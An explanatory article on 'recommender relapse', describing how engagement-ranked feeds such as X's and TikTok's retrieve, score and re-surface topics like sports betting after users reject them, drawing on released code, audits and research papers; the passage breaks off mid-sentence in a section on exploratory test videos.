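# Recommender relapse: why feeds return to topics a user has rejected

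## How an engagement-ranked feed chooses what to show

In recommender relapse, a topic returns to a personalised feed after a user who had rejected it starts watching it again. For example, a TikTok user might tire of sports-betting clips after watching them for months. She presses "Not interested" on some and swipes past the others, and over a few days betting shrinks from a large part of her feed to an occasional clip. Some weeks later, when there is a big match, she watches three or four betting clips to the end. By the next evening, her feed is full of them again.

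For many topics, recommender relapse is harmless or even welcome, since someone who tires of cooking videos and later goes back to them probably wants more. It matters when the user has a reason to avoid the topic. *When "For You" Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested TikTok for relapse with cooking, fitness and sports betting videos, the last two chosen partly because some people consider them harmful. The paper cites research linking sports betting to gambling disorder, with bad consequences more common among younger people, and linking some fitness and dieting content to body dissatisfaction. A person trying to give up betting or strict dieting may slip occasionally, and a feed that responds to each slip by showing more videos on the topic plausibly makes the next slip more likely. The study did not measure this, however. It counted the videos TikTok delivered to accounts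 run by software, and Kaplan and colleagues do not claim that real users would see the same effects.

An engagement-ranked feed orders items by what the user will probably do with them. Engagement means any user action on an item that the platform records, such as watching, liking, sharing or commenting. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, called this a well-known template that most major platforms follow. TikTok, YouTube and Instagram keep their versions private, but X, formerly Twitter, released the code of its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land (2026) reported, and has updated it several times since. This section therefore uses X as its example. The outline probably holds for other feeds, but the details are specific to X.

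### From millions of posts to a few thousand

X has too many posts to examine each one closely every time someone opens the app, so it chooses what to show in two stages. Retrieval picks hundreds or thousands of candidates from all the posts, and ranking then scores and orders them.

Posts from accounts the user follows come from Thunder, a store that keeps recent posts in memory. Posts from other accounts come through Phoenix, the machine-learning system that X (2026) documented in January. Phoenix starts from the user's engagement history, a sequence of posts with their authors and what the user did with each post. A neural network turns that history into a vector, a list of numbers, and another network turns every post into a vector of the same length. Phoenix then takes the dot product of the user's vector and each post's vector, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up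 the results. A higher total means a closer match, and the posts with the highest totals become candidates.

Suppose each vector has two numbers. A user at (0.8, 0.6) and a betting post at (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A gardening post at (−0.6, 0.8) gives −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so it stays out. Real vectors are much longer. The small demonstration model that X (2026) added to the code in May uses 256 numbers per vector.

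The direction of the user's vector represents an interest such as betting, so the procedure doesn't require an entry that reads "likes betting". The vector moves when the user's history changes, but it doesn't depend on recent history alone. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog's walk-through of the code that X released in August and the fullest account of it in English, explains that Phoenix combines recent interactions with a persistent learned representation of the user. New behaviour therefore shifts the pool of candidates without erasing everything the system had learned before.

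Before scoring posts, X removes duplicates, old posts, and posts the user has already seen. It also removes posts by authors the user has blocked or muted, and posts containing a word the user has muted. These rules are hard filters, which remove matching posts regardless of how they would score. If our user mutes the word "parlay" (a combined bet), no post containing it should reach her For You feed, however likely she is to enjoy it. Muting the word doesn't filter out betting posts that don't contain it.

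### Scoring the candidates

The ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. It takes the user's history and a candidate post and estimates the probability of each action on a list. The May documentation from X has fifteen of them. Most are welcome to the platform, such as a like, a reply, a repost, a video view or a decision to follow the author. Four are unwelcome: a press of "Not interested", a block, a mute and a report. X then combines the estimates:

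score = Σ weight × P(action)

The symbol Σ means to add up the products for all the actions on the list. The weights are positive for welcome actions and negative for unwelcome ones.

In an invented example, a feed scores posts on only two actions, watching (weight 1) and pressing "Not interested" (weight −10). The model predicts a 0.6 chance that the user will watch a betting post and a 0.02 chance that she will press "Not interested". The post scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.02 × (−10) = 0.40, which beats a post on another topic at 0.29. If she has rejected several betting clips and the model raises its estimate of another rejection to 0.05, the score drops to 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.10 and the other post wins. The order flips when the predicted chance of rejection passes roughly 0.03, so a small change in that probability can decide what she sees.

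If the predicted rejection stays at 0.05, the betting post overtakes its rival again once the chance of watching exceeds 0.79. The penalty is soft, so a high enough predicted engagement outweighs it, whereas a hard filter removes a post regardless of predicted engagement. Even a post with a negative total stays in X's ranking. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code compresses negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, which places those posts below higher-scoring ones.

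X's actual weights are more lopsided than the invented ones. The company withheld them in January and published them on 13 August. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language account of the release, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link, against −43.2 for "Not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report. Each percentage point of predicted probability that a user will choose "Not interested" therefore lowers a post's score by 0.432, nearly as much as a like predicted with certainty would raise it.

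The weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will act, not a count of past actions. X added a comment the next day to explain this, because readers of the code had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are on average more than a thousand times less probable than likes, so without a large weight they would hardly affect the score. The formula likewise subtracts nothing directly when our user presses "Not interested". A press helps her only as far as it changes what the model predicts for the next betting post or which posts retrieval fetches.

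These weights change over time. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a post that tracks the releases, lists "Not interested" at −55.72 and a like at 0.708 in early December 2026. The penalty has grown in absolute terms and relative to copying a link, which still counts 20, but it has shrunk slightly relative to a like, from about 86 likes to about 79. Whether X has made rejection stronger therefore depends on which action it is weighed against.

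X then adjusts the summed scores. In the August code, it multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75 and lowers the score of each additional post by the same author. A last step spreads out similar posts, which lowers predicted engagement somewhat but may keep a topic from filling the whole feed even when its posts score well. The transformer scores each post independently, but a post's position depends on how the others score. A betting post can therefore rise in the feed with an unchanged score because that day's posts on other topics score lower.

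Published code and weights are still not enough to predict how a given person's feed will respond to a given rejection. X has not published the trained production models, which contain what it has learned from its users' behaviour. As Narayanan pointed out about Twitter's 2023 release, understanding how users and the algorithm influence each other takes experiments.

### Implicit and explicit signals

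The system bases its predictions on explicit and implicit signals. An explicit signal is a deliberate statement of preference, such as a like or a press of "Not interested". An implicit signal is behaviour from which the system infers interest or disinterest, such as watching a video to the end or swiping it away after a second. A user can reject a topic by pressing "Not interested" or by skipping posts about it.

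Implicit signals are far more common than explicit ones. Somebody who scrolls through 200 videos produces a viewing time for each one but may not press a single button. TikTok encourages this by advising people who want a better feed to "simply use and enjoy the app". Its "Not interested" button is in the share menu or appears after a long press on the video, and Kaplan and colleagues note that some users may never find it.

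Viewing time doesn't distinguish enjoyment from other reasons for watching. People linger over an accident, or over a bet they wish they had not placed, and those seconds look the same in the data as seconds of pleasure. In 2023, Narayanan thought it a good sign that Twitter's formula appeared to leave out predictions of implicit actions such as viewing, because a feed that optimises for them amplifies material people cannot help staring at. X has since included viewing time. Its August code adds 0.004 for each second a user is predicted to spend on a post, so 125 predicted seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty. That weight is modest, but viewing time may come to matter more. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported in October that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading. This is unhelpful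 for people trying to avoid a topic, because a lapse usually consists only of watching.

### Relapse, rebound and persistence

When users complain that a topic "came back", they can mean any of several events, each of which indicates a different fault. All of these events concern the topic share, the percentage of items in a stretch of the feed that belong to the topic.

Relapse is a rise in a topic's share of the feed after a user who rejected the topic engages with it again, measured against an identical account that keeps rejecting it. Suppose two accounts with the same history both skip betting clips until betting falls from 40% of the feed to 5%. The first account then starts watching the clips again, while the second keeps skipping them. If betting makes up 25% of the first account's next 200 videos and 4% of the second's, the first account has relapsed. The comparison is needed because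 a topic's share can also rise for reasons unrelated to the user, such as a cup final.

In rebound, a topic's share of the feed rises after the user stops sending rejections, even though she hasn't engaged with the topic again. For example, she might press "Not interested" until betting falls to 5% of her feed, leave the app for a month, and return to find it at 20%, perhaps because the platform had set her rejections to expire. Rebound is hard to isolate because a user who stops pressing the button but still swipes past every betting clip is still rejecting the topic implicitly.

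With persistence, the topic never noticeably fades. Betting filled 40% of the feed before the user pressed the button a hundred times and fills 38% afterward. In earlier interview research, TikTok users complained that "Not interested" does nothing, which is a description of persistence.

A topic dominates a feed when it fills more of it than any other topic does. In a very varied feed, 12% might be enough, so dominance means little unless the topic share is also given. Relapse does not imply dominance. Kaplan and colleagues count a relapse when the account that resumed watching receives significantly more topic videos than its twin, at the 99% confidence level. An account that received 20 topic videos out of 200 would meet that test if its twin received 4 out of 200, but the topic would still fill only a tenth of its feed.

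Newspapers have confused relapse with rebound. In June 2026 PCWPlus' *Pár perc alatt elbukhat a TikTok „Nem érdekel” gombja*, in Hungarian, and Al Bilad's *زر "غير مهتم" في "تيك توك" يخيب ظنون المستخدمين* (2026), in Arabic, both reported that unwanted videos return within minutes once a user stops pressing "Not interested", which would be rebound. In the experiment, the accounts also went back to watching the topic. The mistake is understandable, because the paper's abstract mentions that accounts "cease to indicate disinterest" but not that they resumed watching. The difference affects what a user needs to do. She can stop pressing the button if feeds only relapse, as long as she does not watch the topic, but she has to keep pressing it indefinitely if they rebound. The TikTok audit cannot show whether rebound happens as well, because every account that stopped rejecting a topic also started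 watching it.

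## What happens to a rejection inside the recommender

Suppose our user is watching a clip in which a retired footballer previews Saturday's match and reads out the odds. She presses "Not interested", and the platform records the user, the post and the time. That record has no effect until some part of the recommender uses it. A filter might remove certain posts, or a rule might lower their scores. The ranking model might use the press as part of her history, and engineers might add it to the next model's training data. How much betting content she sees tomorrow depends on which of these mechanisms the platform has built.

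### What one press covers

Her button press doesn't show whether she objected to that clip, the footballer, betting, or football in general. Meta (2022) described this problem when it introduced "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons on Facebook. If someone clicks "Show Less" on a cousin's post about a new convertible, they may want fewer posts by the cousin or fewer posts about cars. Some people like a post and then ask to see fewer like it, possibly because they have had enough of the subject.

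If a rejection applies only to the rejected item, it achieves almost nothing, because feeds such as X's already remove posts the user has seen. It has more effect on a music service, where songs repeat. Mei, Bembom and Ehmann (2024), in *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization*, studied internet radio, where a song that gets a thumbs-down generally doesn't play again. Even there, it is unclear how widely a thumbs-down applies, since a listener may give the same song a thumbs-up on one station and a thumbs-down on another.

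If the recommender applies a rejection only to the creator, rejecting a footballer's betting clip removes that footballer's posts from the feed but leaves every other account that posts about betting. A user who gets betting clips from 40 accounts and rejects one clip from each of five can still get them from the other 35.

For a rejection to cover a whole topic, the platform has to decide which posts belong to it. At Meta, Show Less lowers the ranking score of the post and of similar content. A neural network measures the similarity using vectors like those in X's retrieval, so the topic's boundary is fuzzy. Pressing Show Less on the footballer's clip may also push down match previews she enjoys, while a clip of a man in his car explaining a combined bet may be too different to be affected.

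### Ranking lower without fetching less

Unlike a block or a mute, "Not interested" apparently triggers no filter on X. X's May 2026 documentation lists twelve filters, and none of them responds to the button, so the button's only documented effect is the soft penalty in ranking.

X says retrieval uses a history of what she "liked, replied to, shared, etc." If the retrieval network also receives her rejections, and has learned to treat them as rejections, then rejecting a post could move her vector away from betting. The documentation doesn't specify whether it does. If it doesn't, the system will continue to retrieve betting posts because of her months of watching, and the ranking stage will have to lower their rank each time she opens the app.

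Ranking has trouble keeping a rejected topic out of the feed because the pool of candidates is so much larger than the feed. Suppose retrieval fetches 1,000 posts, 300 of them about betting, and the app shows a user 35. If ranking keeps out 98% of the betting posts after she rejects the topic, the remaining six still make up 17% of her feed. If retrieval had fetched only 30 betting posts, the same ranking would have let through fewer than one on average. A platform that wants a topic gone therefore gets more from a modest change in retrieval than from making an already strict ranking penalty slightly stricter.

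A press may also come too late to affect posts that already have scores. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X stores up to 750 scored candidates for 180 seconds. If at least 500 are available when the user refreshes, X can reuse them without running retrieval or the ranking model again. Our user could press "Not interested", refresh a minute later and get more betting posts that were scored before she pressed it. She might conclude that the button is broken, although this particular delay lasts three minutes at most.

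### Rejections that expire

Some rejections have worked only for a fixed time. The code that Twitter released in 2023, before it became X, contains two timers that set this limit. They are no longer in use, but they show exactly how a platform can make a rejection wear off.

The first timer started when a user asked to "see fewer" posts from an account. For 14 days, Twitter filtered that account's posts out. They then became eligible again, but with a reduced score. On day *d* after the request, Twitter multiplied the score by

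m(d) = 0.2 + 0.8 × (d − 14) / 140

so the multiplier rose by a little under 0.006 a day until the posts were back at full strength on day 154. The table applies it to a post that would otherwise score 0.40, like the betting post in the invented example of the previous section.

| Days since "see fewer" | Multiplier | Score of the post |
|---|---|---|
| 0–13 | filtered out | none |
| 14 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
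| 49 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 84 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 119 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 154 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

In that example, the rival post scores 0.29. The betting post overtakes it on day 106, nearly seven weeks before the discount ends. A post with a higher initial score would overtake it sooner, and one that scored 1.50 would do so on day 14, as soon as the filter lifted. This is rebound, limited to one account, because it can happen without the user engaging with the account again.

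The rule applied to accounts, regardless of topic. It could lower a post's score because of the account that wrote it, the account that reposted it, or an account whose like or follow had brought it into the feed. If several people's likes had brought the post in, Twitter lowered its score only if the user had asked to see fewer likes from all of them, and then applied the mildest of the discounts. Betting posts from an account the user had never complained about kept their full score. Repeating the request about one author didn't increase the discount, because the code kept a single multiplier for each author.

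The second timer applied to suggestion modules, the blocks that a feed inserts between posts, such as a list of accounts to follow. Dismissing one hid that type of module for seven days. A second dismissal hid it for 14 days, a third for 21, and every later one for 28. This rule at least gave repeated rejections more weight, but the 28-day cap meant that no rejection was ever permanent. A user who dismissed the same type of module every time it reappeared would see it 14 more times in a year if it always returned as soon as the timer expired.

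Both timers are probably gone, though the evidence isn't conclusive. Neither appears in X's later documentation. The May 2026 documentation lists no step that depends on the age of a rejection, and X writes there that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", though "most" allows for exceptions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes five adjustments that follow the weighted sum in the August code, and none of them is a feedback timer. But neither text is a complete inventory, and the code keeps changing; Mick counts 211 files in the early December release alone.

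A rejection can also expire without a timer, because a model uses only a limited stretch of history. The model that Mei and colleagues trained on data from Pandora, an internet radio service, used at most 400 pieces of feedback per listener, none more than a year old. Once a thumbs-down falls outside that window, the model no longer receives it. Old thumbs-ups drop out too, so a short history doesn't automatically favour the rejected topic. But in that part of the data, a listener who firmly rejected something 13 months ago looks the same as one who never came across it.

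### Success cuts off the evidence

Explicit rejections are rare. Meta noted that a person might use Show More or Show Less once a month but like or comment on posts every day, so it had orders of magnitude less data on the buttons than on ordinary interactions. Even on Pandora, where the thumbs-down is a familiar feature, the training data contained four thumbs-up and 13 skips for each thumbs-down.

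An effective rejection makes this scarcity worse. Once betting clips stop arriving, the user has none left to reject, so the system collects no further evidence that she dislikes them. Kaplan and colleagues limited each phase of the TikTok audit to 200 videos partly because too much negative feedback might have left no topic videos to test with in the last phase.

A deliberately crude estimator shows what this can do. Suppose a feed predicts the chance that a user will watch the next betting clip from a simple count:

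predicted watch rate = watches / (watches + skips)

Suppose two users have each watched 89 betting clips, a plausible number for a test like the TikTok audit. The first starts skipping them, and the feed delivers 32 more before the topic fades. Her predicted watch rate is 89/121, or 74%. The second presses "Not interested", which works faster, so she receives and rejects only ten more. If the estimator counts a press as one skip, her predicted rate is 89/99, or 90%. The system therefore estimates that the second user is more interested in betting clips, even though she used the more effective control to reject them.

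A filter or a scoring penalty can make betting fade from her feed despite that estimate. But the estimate has hardly changed and is still 90%, so betting can return if the penalty weakens.

One correction is to count each press more heavily. If a press counts as 20 skips, the second user's predicted rate drops to 89/289, or 31%. A weight of nine is just enough to bring it below half. But it is hard to choose a weight that suits everybody. With a weight of 20, the predicted rate for someone who has watched five cooking videos falls from 100% to 20% after one accidental press.

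Forgetting old behaviour helps little when a user has produced few new events. If the estimator uses only the last 50 betting clips, the first user's record contains 18 watches and 32 skips, which gives an estimate of 36%. The second user has made only ten rejections, so her record still contains 40 watches, which gives an estimate of 80%.

Pressing the button can even add to the evidence that a user is interested. In the TikTok audit, the accounts that explicitly rejected a topic watched each video on it before marking the video "Not interested". A person would also spend at least a few seconds on a clip while finding the button. If the estimator recorded both a watch and a rejection each time, the second user would have 99 watches and ten rejections, and her predicted rate would rise slightly to 91%.

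Large platforms use neural networks, which can do much better than this count. Given enough examples, a network could learn that ten rejections in a row usually mean someone has given up a topic, no matter how long she watched it before. How engineers train the network determines whether it gets enough examples and learns this pattern from them.

### Why models learn dislike poorly

A sequential recommender predicts a user's next item from the items that came before. Ivanova, Frolov and Vasilev (2025) point out in *Benefiting from Negative yet Informative Feedback by Contrasting Opposing Sequential Patterns* that such models usually focus on positive interactions. Engineers can leave negative interactions out of the history or mix them in with the rest, and each choice causes a different problem.

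If the history contains only likes, the model has no record of a rejection. It cannot distinguish a user who rejected betting content from one who hasn't come across any lately.

Mixing everything together can be worse. Ivanova and colleagues tested this with SASRec, a standard transformer, on datasets of film and shopping ratings. They measured how often the model's ten recommendations included the item a person interacted with next, separately for items the person then rated well and those they rated badly. A good recommender should recommend many of the first kind and few of the second.

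On a dataset of a million film ratings, the version trained only on positive interactions had the next film in its top ten 16% of the time when the viewer liked the film and 9% when the viewer did not. For the version trained on the whole history, the figures were 17% and 18%, so it no longer favoured films the viewer would like over those they would dislike.

This makes sense because the model was trained to predict the next interaction of any kind, and its input didn't mark which films the viewer had disliked. Somebody who rated three horror films badly still watched them, and may well watch a fourth. By the same logic, a model trained this way would treat ten betting clips that a user rejected the same as ten that the user hadn't rejected.

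The whole-history model did distinguish liked from disliked titles on data from Kion, a film and television service. Ivanova and colleagues counted a title as disliked if the viewer had watched only a small part of it. The model's top ten included 22% of the liked titles and 15% of the disliked ones. Kion's data resemble a video feed's more closely than star ratings do, so TikTok's models might also separate liked from disliked videos reasonably well without special treatment. But the model trained only on positive interactions separated Kion's titles better, with 21% of the liked titles and 11% of the disliked ones in its top ten.

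X's ranking model has an advantage over both versions because it predicts "Not interested" as a separate action. But training a model also requires suitable examples of what a user does not want, and these are often missing. Developers usually substitute random items, assuming that the user would probably not have chosen them. Mei and colleagues found that this makes the training too easy. Their models distinguished a song that a listener liked from a random song more than 99% of the time. Choosing between a liked and a disliked song from the same station was much harder, because the two sounded alike and many other listeners had given the disliked one a thumbs-up. When the models were trained on random songs instead of real rejections, accuracy on this harder test fell by 6.3 percentage points on Pandora's data and 5.4 on Spotify's.

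A random contrast might pair a betting clip our user watched last spring with a gardening video. From this pair, the model learns that she prefers betting to gardening, which was true at the time, but nothing about her decision to stop.

The choice of whom to train on can widen the gap. About a third of the listeners in Pandora's data had skipped songs but never given a thumbs-up. Mei and colleagues had to exclude them because each training example needed a liked song as its target. The model could still make recommendations for these listeners, but it had learned only from people who had given a thumbs-up.

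Meta first trained its model on related tasks for which it had more data, such as predicting what people would like or share, and then adjusted it with Show More and Show Less. Most people rarely use these buttons, so a model that estimated the chance of a press would have given very low numbers for many users and hardly affected their feeds. Meta instead trained the model to estimate which of the two buttons a person would choose if they had to choose one. That produces a usable prediction for everyone, including people who have never pressed either. But the model's representation of a post is still initially based on what makes people like it, and a popular betting clip scores well on that. Meta didn't report how much of this effect remains after the later adjustment.

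If ten presses barely change the model's prediction for the next betting clip, even a very large weight on that prediction will do little to lower the clip's score. This qualifies the optimistic advice in Narayanan's 2023 analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He noted the high weight that Twitter's formula gave to predicted negative feedback and concluded that users could improve their feeds by spending some time teaching the algorithm what they didn't want.

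### How much of this applies to TikTok

TikTok's code is private, so outsiders have to infer which of these mechanisms it uses from the videos it delivers. Kaplan and colleagues found that skipping videos on a topic reduced how many appeared, and that pressing "Not interested" usually had a larger effect. The first result shows that TikTok's system responds to implicit rejection. The second is harder to interpret because TikTok might give a press more weight than a skip in ranking, fetch fewer videos on the topic, or filter some of them out, and any of these would produce a feed with less betting in it.

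Whether rejections expire on TikTok is even less certain. A timer like Twitter's would cause rebound, but the TikTok audit could not test for that. To detect rebound, researchers would have to reject a topic and then wait for weeks without sending any new signals about it.

The system also may not treat a test account's actions as it would a person's. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments with sock puppets, which are accounts run by researchers' software, and found that watching had the strongest effect on the feed. But account data obtained under the GDPR, the European data protection law, showed signs that TikTok's recommender may have ignored likes and follows in some of the tests. Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that at least some presses of "Not interested" do register, but if TikTok discounts some presses from automated accounts, audits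 will understate what the button does for real users.

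## How renewed watching brings a topic back

When our user lapses after a successful rejection, how fast betting clips return depends partly on how quickly the feed updates its estimate of her interest and partly on whether it still uses what she watched before the rejection. It also depends on how often the feed shows her a betting clip as a test, because none of this can start until one reaches her.

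### How quickly an estimate recovers

A simple way to keep an estimate current is to move it part of the way toward each new outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if she watches a betting clip and 0 if she skips it. The 0.1 is the learning rate, the fraction of the gap between the estimate and the outcome that each update closes. If the estimate starts at 0.90, one skip lowers it to 0.81, a second lowers it to 0.73, and 20 skips in total lower it to 0.11. If she then starts watching, 10 clips raise the estimate to 0.69 and 20 raise it to 0.89. Even a lapse of three or four clips raises it to 0.35 or 0.42.

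The counting estimator in the previous section stood at 74% after 89 watches and 32 skips, and ten more watches would raise it only to 76%. It gives every event the same weight, so it changes little when a user rejects a topic or returns to it. The updating rule instead reduces the weight of all earlier outcomes by a tenth with each new one, and after 20 outcomes the earlier history accounts for only 12% of the estimate. The estimate therefore falls quickly after a rejection and rises just as quickly when the user starts watching the topic again.

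A single watch raises an estimate most when the estimate is very low, because each step is larger the further the outcome is from the estimate. Ten more skips would lower the estimate from 0.11 to 0.04. One watch would then raise it to 0.13, more than cancelling all ten skips.

Recommenders that represent users and items as vectors can learn in a similar way. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, analysed a system in which an item's score *s* is the dot product of the user's vector *u* and the item's vector *x*. A function σ turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. If the user's response *y* is 1 for a watch and 0 for a skip, the update for one item is

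new *u* = *u* + η × (*y* − σ(*s*)) × *x*

Here η is the learning rate, and the bracket is again the outcome minus the prediction. But this update moves the user's whole vector toward the item she watched, so it also raises the scores of similar items. If she watches a footballer's match preview, the score of a betting clip she has never seen may go up.

On X, a new watch can change the feed without retraining the model, because X fetches the user's recent engagements at the start of each request and uses them in both retrieval and ranking. The effects on the two stages multiply. With 30 betting candidates and a ranking stage that lets through 2% of them, as in the earlier example, our user sees an average of 0.6 betting posts in a feed of 35. If a few watches triple both numbers, 90 candidates at 6% yield 5.4 posts, or 15% of the feed. X's documentation doesn't specify how strongly a few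 watches affect either stage.

Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* that new TikTok accounts began to receive markedly more videos on their assigned topic after about 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food. The accounts rewatched videos on that topic, liked them and followed their creators, so a person who only watches may send a weaker signal.

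### The loop between estimate and exposure

The updating rule counts only betting clips, but most of the videos our user scrolls past are about something else. When the estimate is lower, the feed shows her fewer betting clips, so she takes longer to skip or watch 20 of them. Suppose the topic share is always half the estimate, so that betting clips make up 45% of the feed at an estimate of 0.90 and about 5% at 0.11. The table gives the average number of videos on all topics that she scrolls through at each stage.

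| What she does | Change in estimate | Videos on all topics |
|---|---|---|
| Skips ten betting clips | 0.90 to 0.31 | 37 |
| Skips ten more | 0.31 to 0.11 | 107 |
| Watches ten | 0.11 to 0.69 | 64 |
| Watches ten more | 0.69 to 0.89 | 25 |

The rejection takes about 144 videos and the return only 89, although skips and watches follow the same rule. The difference arises because betting clips become rarer as the estimate falls, which slows unlearning, and more common as it rises, which speeds up relearning. Lowering the estimate from 0.11 to 0.04 would take another 307 videos, but a single watch can raise it back to 0.11.

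Kalimeris and colleagues describe the exposure side of this loop with a standard formula called softmax. The probability that the system shows item *x* is

f(*x*) = e^(β × score of *x*) / Σ e^(β × score)

where the sum runs over all the items. The parameter β sets how strongly the feed favours high scores. An item that scores one point above another is 1.6 times as likely to appear when β is 0.5, and 7.4 times as likely when β is 2. In their simulations, a higher β concentrated recommendations faster on the items that had matched the user from the start.

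They also assume that users drift toward what they already seem to like, so a user is slightly more likely than the system predicts to respond well to an item with a positive score, and slightly less likely if the score is negative. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the item features are also uncorrelated and the system makes the average update, each nonzero score keeps its sign and moves further from zero at every step.

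While a rejected topic's score is negative, the loop keeps lowering it, which helps a user who wants the topic gone. A relapse starts only if she watches clips that the system expects her to skip. Once she has watched enough of them to make the score positive, the loop raises it further.

She may not need to watch betting clips first for them to return. Kalimeris and colleagues simulated 100,000 items, at most 1% of them of a rare type, and users who initially leaned toward that type. The rare items became increasingly likely to be recommended, even when they made up only 0.1% of the total. Ordinary items that resembled them acted as a "bridge". Football previews might lead back to betting in the same way, although the simulated users had never rejected anything.

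A second loop may run inside the person. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), the changing quantity is the user's own interest μ in an item, and the system's estimate is separate:

μ after a click = μ + δ

μ after no click = μ − δ

The chance of a click is σ(μ), so a click on an item with a positive δ makes the next click more likely. Jiang and colleagues simulated 100 items, with five shown at each step. Every recommender except the random one soon narrowed both the feed and the user's strongest interests to the five items that reinforced themselves most. If people work like this, a returning bettor's feed fills with betting partly because she has become more interested in it, and the system's higher estimate of her interest is correct.

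Neither model shows that people actually behave this way. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that interest can't be observed directly, so studying the process reliably would require a good proxy. Kalimeris and colleagues object that the earlier model treats items as independent, so a user's reaction to one item gives no information about similar ones. Their own model corrects this but still assumes that the user's preferences drift. The TikTok audit could not have detected such a drift because its accounts followed fixed instructions on what to watch.

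Kalimeris and colleagues ran an experiment on a real video feed at Facebook. They selected people for whom borderline nudity had averaged more than 25% of the videos they saw over a week. For 37,000 of them, Facebook multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, while a control group of the same size kept the normal feed. The groups began with about the same exposure, and over three weeks the treated group saw progressively less of this material. The loop would widen the gap between the groups in this way, because people who see fewer such videos also send fewer signals in their favour. But the gap would also widen if the reduction reached people gradually, so the experiment is only weak evidence for the loop.

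How far the loop goes also depends on how often the user accepts what the feed offers. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, by Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, uses a simulation to reconcile two findings. Software that blindly follows recommendations ends up with increasingly extreme content, but records of real users suggest that recommenders are not the main reason people see it. In the simulation, people rarely choose niche items that are of little use to them, and the recommender can then show fewer of those items.

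The same reasoning applies to relapse. Under the updating rule, the estimate climbs toward 1 if our user watches every betting clip, but settles around 0.33 if she watches only one in three. Test accounts that watch every clip on a topic, like those of Kaplan and colleagues, therefore probably bring the topic back more strongly than a user who watches only some of the clips.

### Old watches that count again

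Under the updating rule, our user's months of betting clips would hardly matter after a few dozen skips. But large platforms increasingly use models that can go back to such old behaviour. *Search-based User Interest Modeling with Lifelong Sequential Behavior Data* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes an influential early design from Alibaba, the Chinese shopping company, which used it to predict clicks on adverts.

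For each candidate, the system first searches up to 54,000 of the user's past actions for those in the candidate's category. It passes at most 200 of these to a second stage, which weighs each action by its relevance to the candidate and by how long ago it happened.

If a video feed worked this way, it would look up the betting clips our user watched last spring every time it scored a betting clip. The hundreds of gardening and cooking videos she has watched since would make no difference, because the search leaves them out. In a model that uses only her latest actions, those videos would eventually push the betting clips out of the history.

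To check whether the old actions affected what people clicked, Qi and colleagues compared the new model with an earlier one that used only the previous 14 days of behaviour. For categories that shoppers had used within 14 days, clicks hardly differed between the two models. The new model produced a larger share of clicks in categories that shoppers had left alone for longer. On average, clicks came 13.3 days after the shopper's last action in the same category, against 11.2 days under the earlier model. This is good evidence that a model can revive a dormant interest, but there is no sign that these shoppers had rejected the categories they stopped looking at.

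Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, adapted the idea to video. In *TWIN* (2023), Chang, Zang and colleagues report that the first search was often too crude. In a small test, only 40 of the 100 actions it returned were among the 100 the second stage would have ranked highest. They used the same measure of relevance in both stages, so the system could pick the 100 most relevant actions from tens of thousands. Kuaishou deployed the system to 346 million daily users. The record of each action includes when it happened and how long the video played, so the model can tell a full watch from a skip.

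The successor, *TWIN V2* (2024), covers a user's whole history on the app by grouping similar actions into clusters and weighting each cluster according to its size. Several hundred betting clips that a user has watched could then count for more than ten clips watched out of passing interest.

*SequenceO1* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking model at Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, that uses up to 100,000 past actions per user, roughly a year of heavy use. The model processes the latest 10,000 actions individually at each request. It also compresses the full history into a summary of about a thousand vectors, which it can reuse for up to an hour. A new watch therefore enters the recent history immediately and the long summary within about an hour.

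Long user histories are not unusual. *ChronicleRec* (2026) describes a public dataset of short-video use in which users average almost 12,000 recorded events and the most active have up to 228,000. *KuaFu* (2026) reports that Tencent has used compressed long histories in its advertising and recommendations for ten months, but still lists better modelling of how long-term preferences evolve as future work.

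Engineers have good reasons to keep records of old behaviour. Guan and colleagues write that long histories contain "recurring intents, and periodic patterns" that short ones miss. Someone who watches skiing every winter probably wants it back in December without having to train the feed again. A football fan who gives up betting each May and resumes each August could look much the same in the data, even if she regrets resuming every time.

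Long histories include rejections as well as watches. Douyin's model uses the type of each past action, and removing the component that combines actions with videos made its predictions worse. When Guan and colleagues compared the new model with the system it replaced, predictions of "Dislike" improved more than those of any other response. In a month-long test on Douyin, dislikes fell by 7%. Longer memory may help many people avoid unwanted videos. But the 7% is an average over all users, so it doesn't show what happened to those who rejected a topic and later watched it again.

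Guan and colleagues describe only Douyin, so it is also unclear how much of this applies to TikTok. The TikTok audit couldn't have tested it, because its accounts had a history of only about 400 feed videos when they resumed watching, about a twenty-fifth of what Douyin's recent window holds. An old habit could have a much larger effect on someone who has used the app for years, or the years of other viewing could dilute that effect.

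### Test videos

Recommenders explore, meaning they show some items partly to learn how a user responds. Without exploration, a feed would show only what it predicted she would watch and could not detect changes in her tastes. But when an exploratory item is about a topic she has rejected, she may lapse and watch it.

One of the algorithms that Jiang and colleagues simulated, known as UCB for "upper confidence bound", shows why a rejected topic may come up for testing again. It ranks each option by

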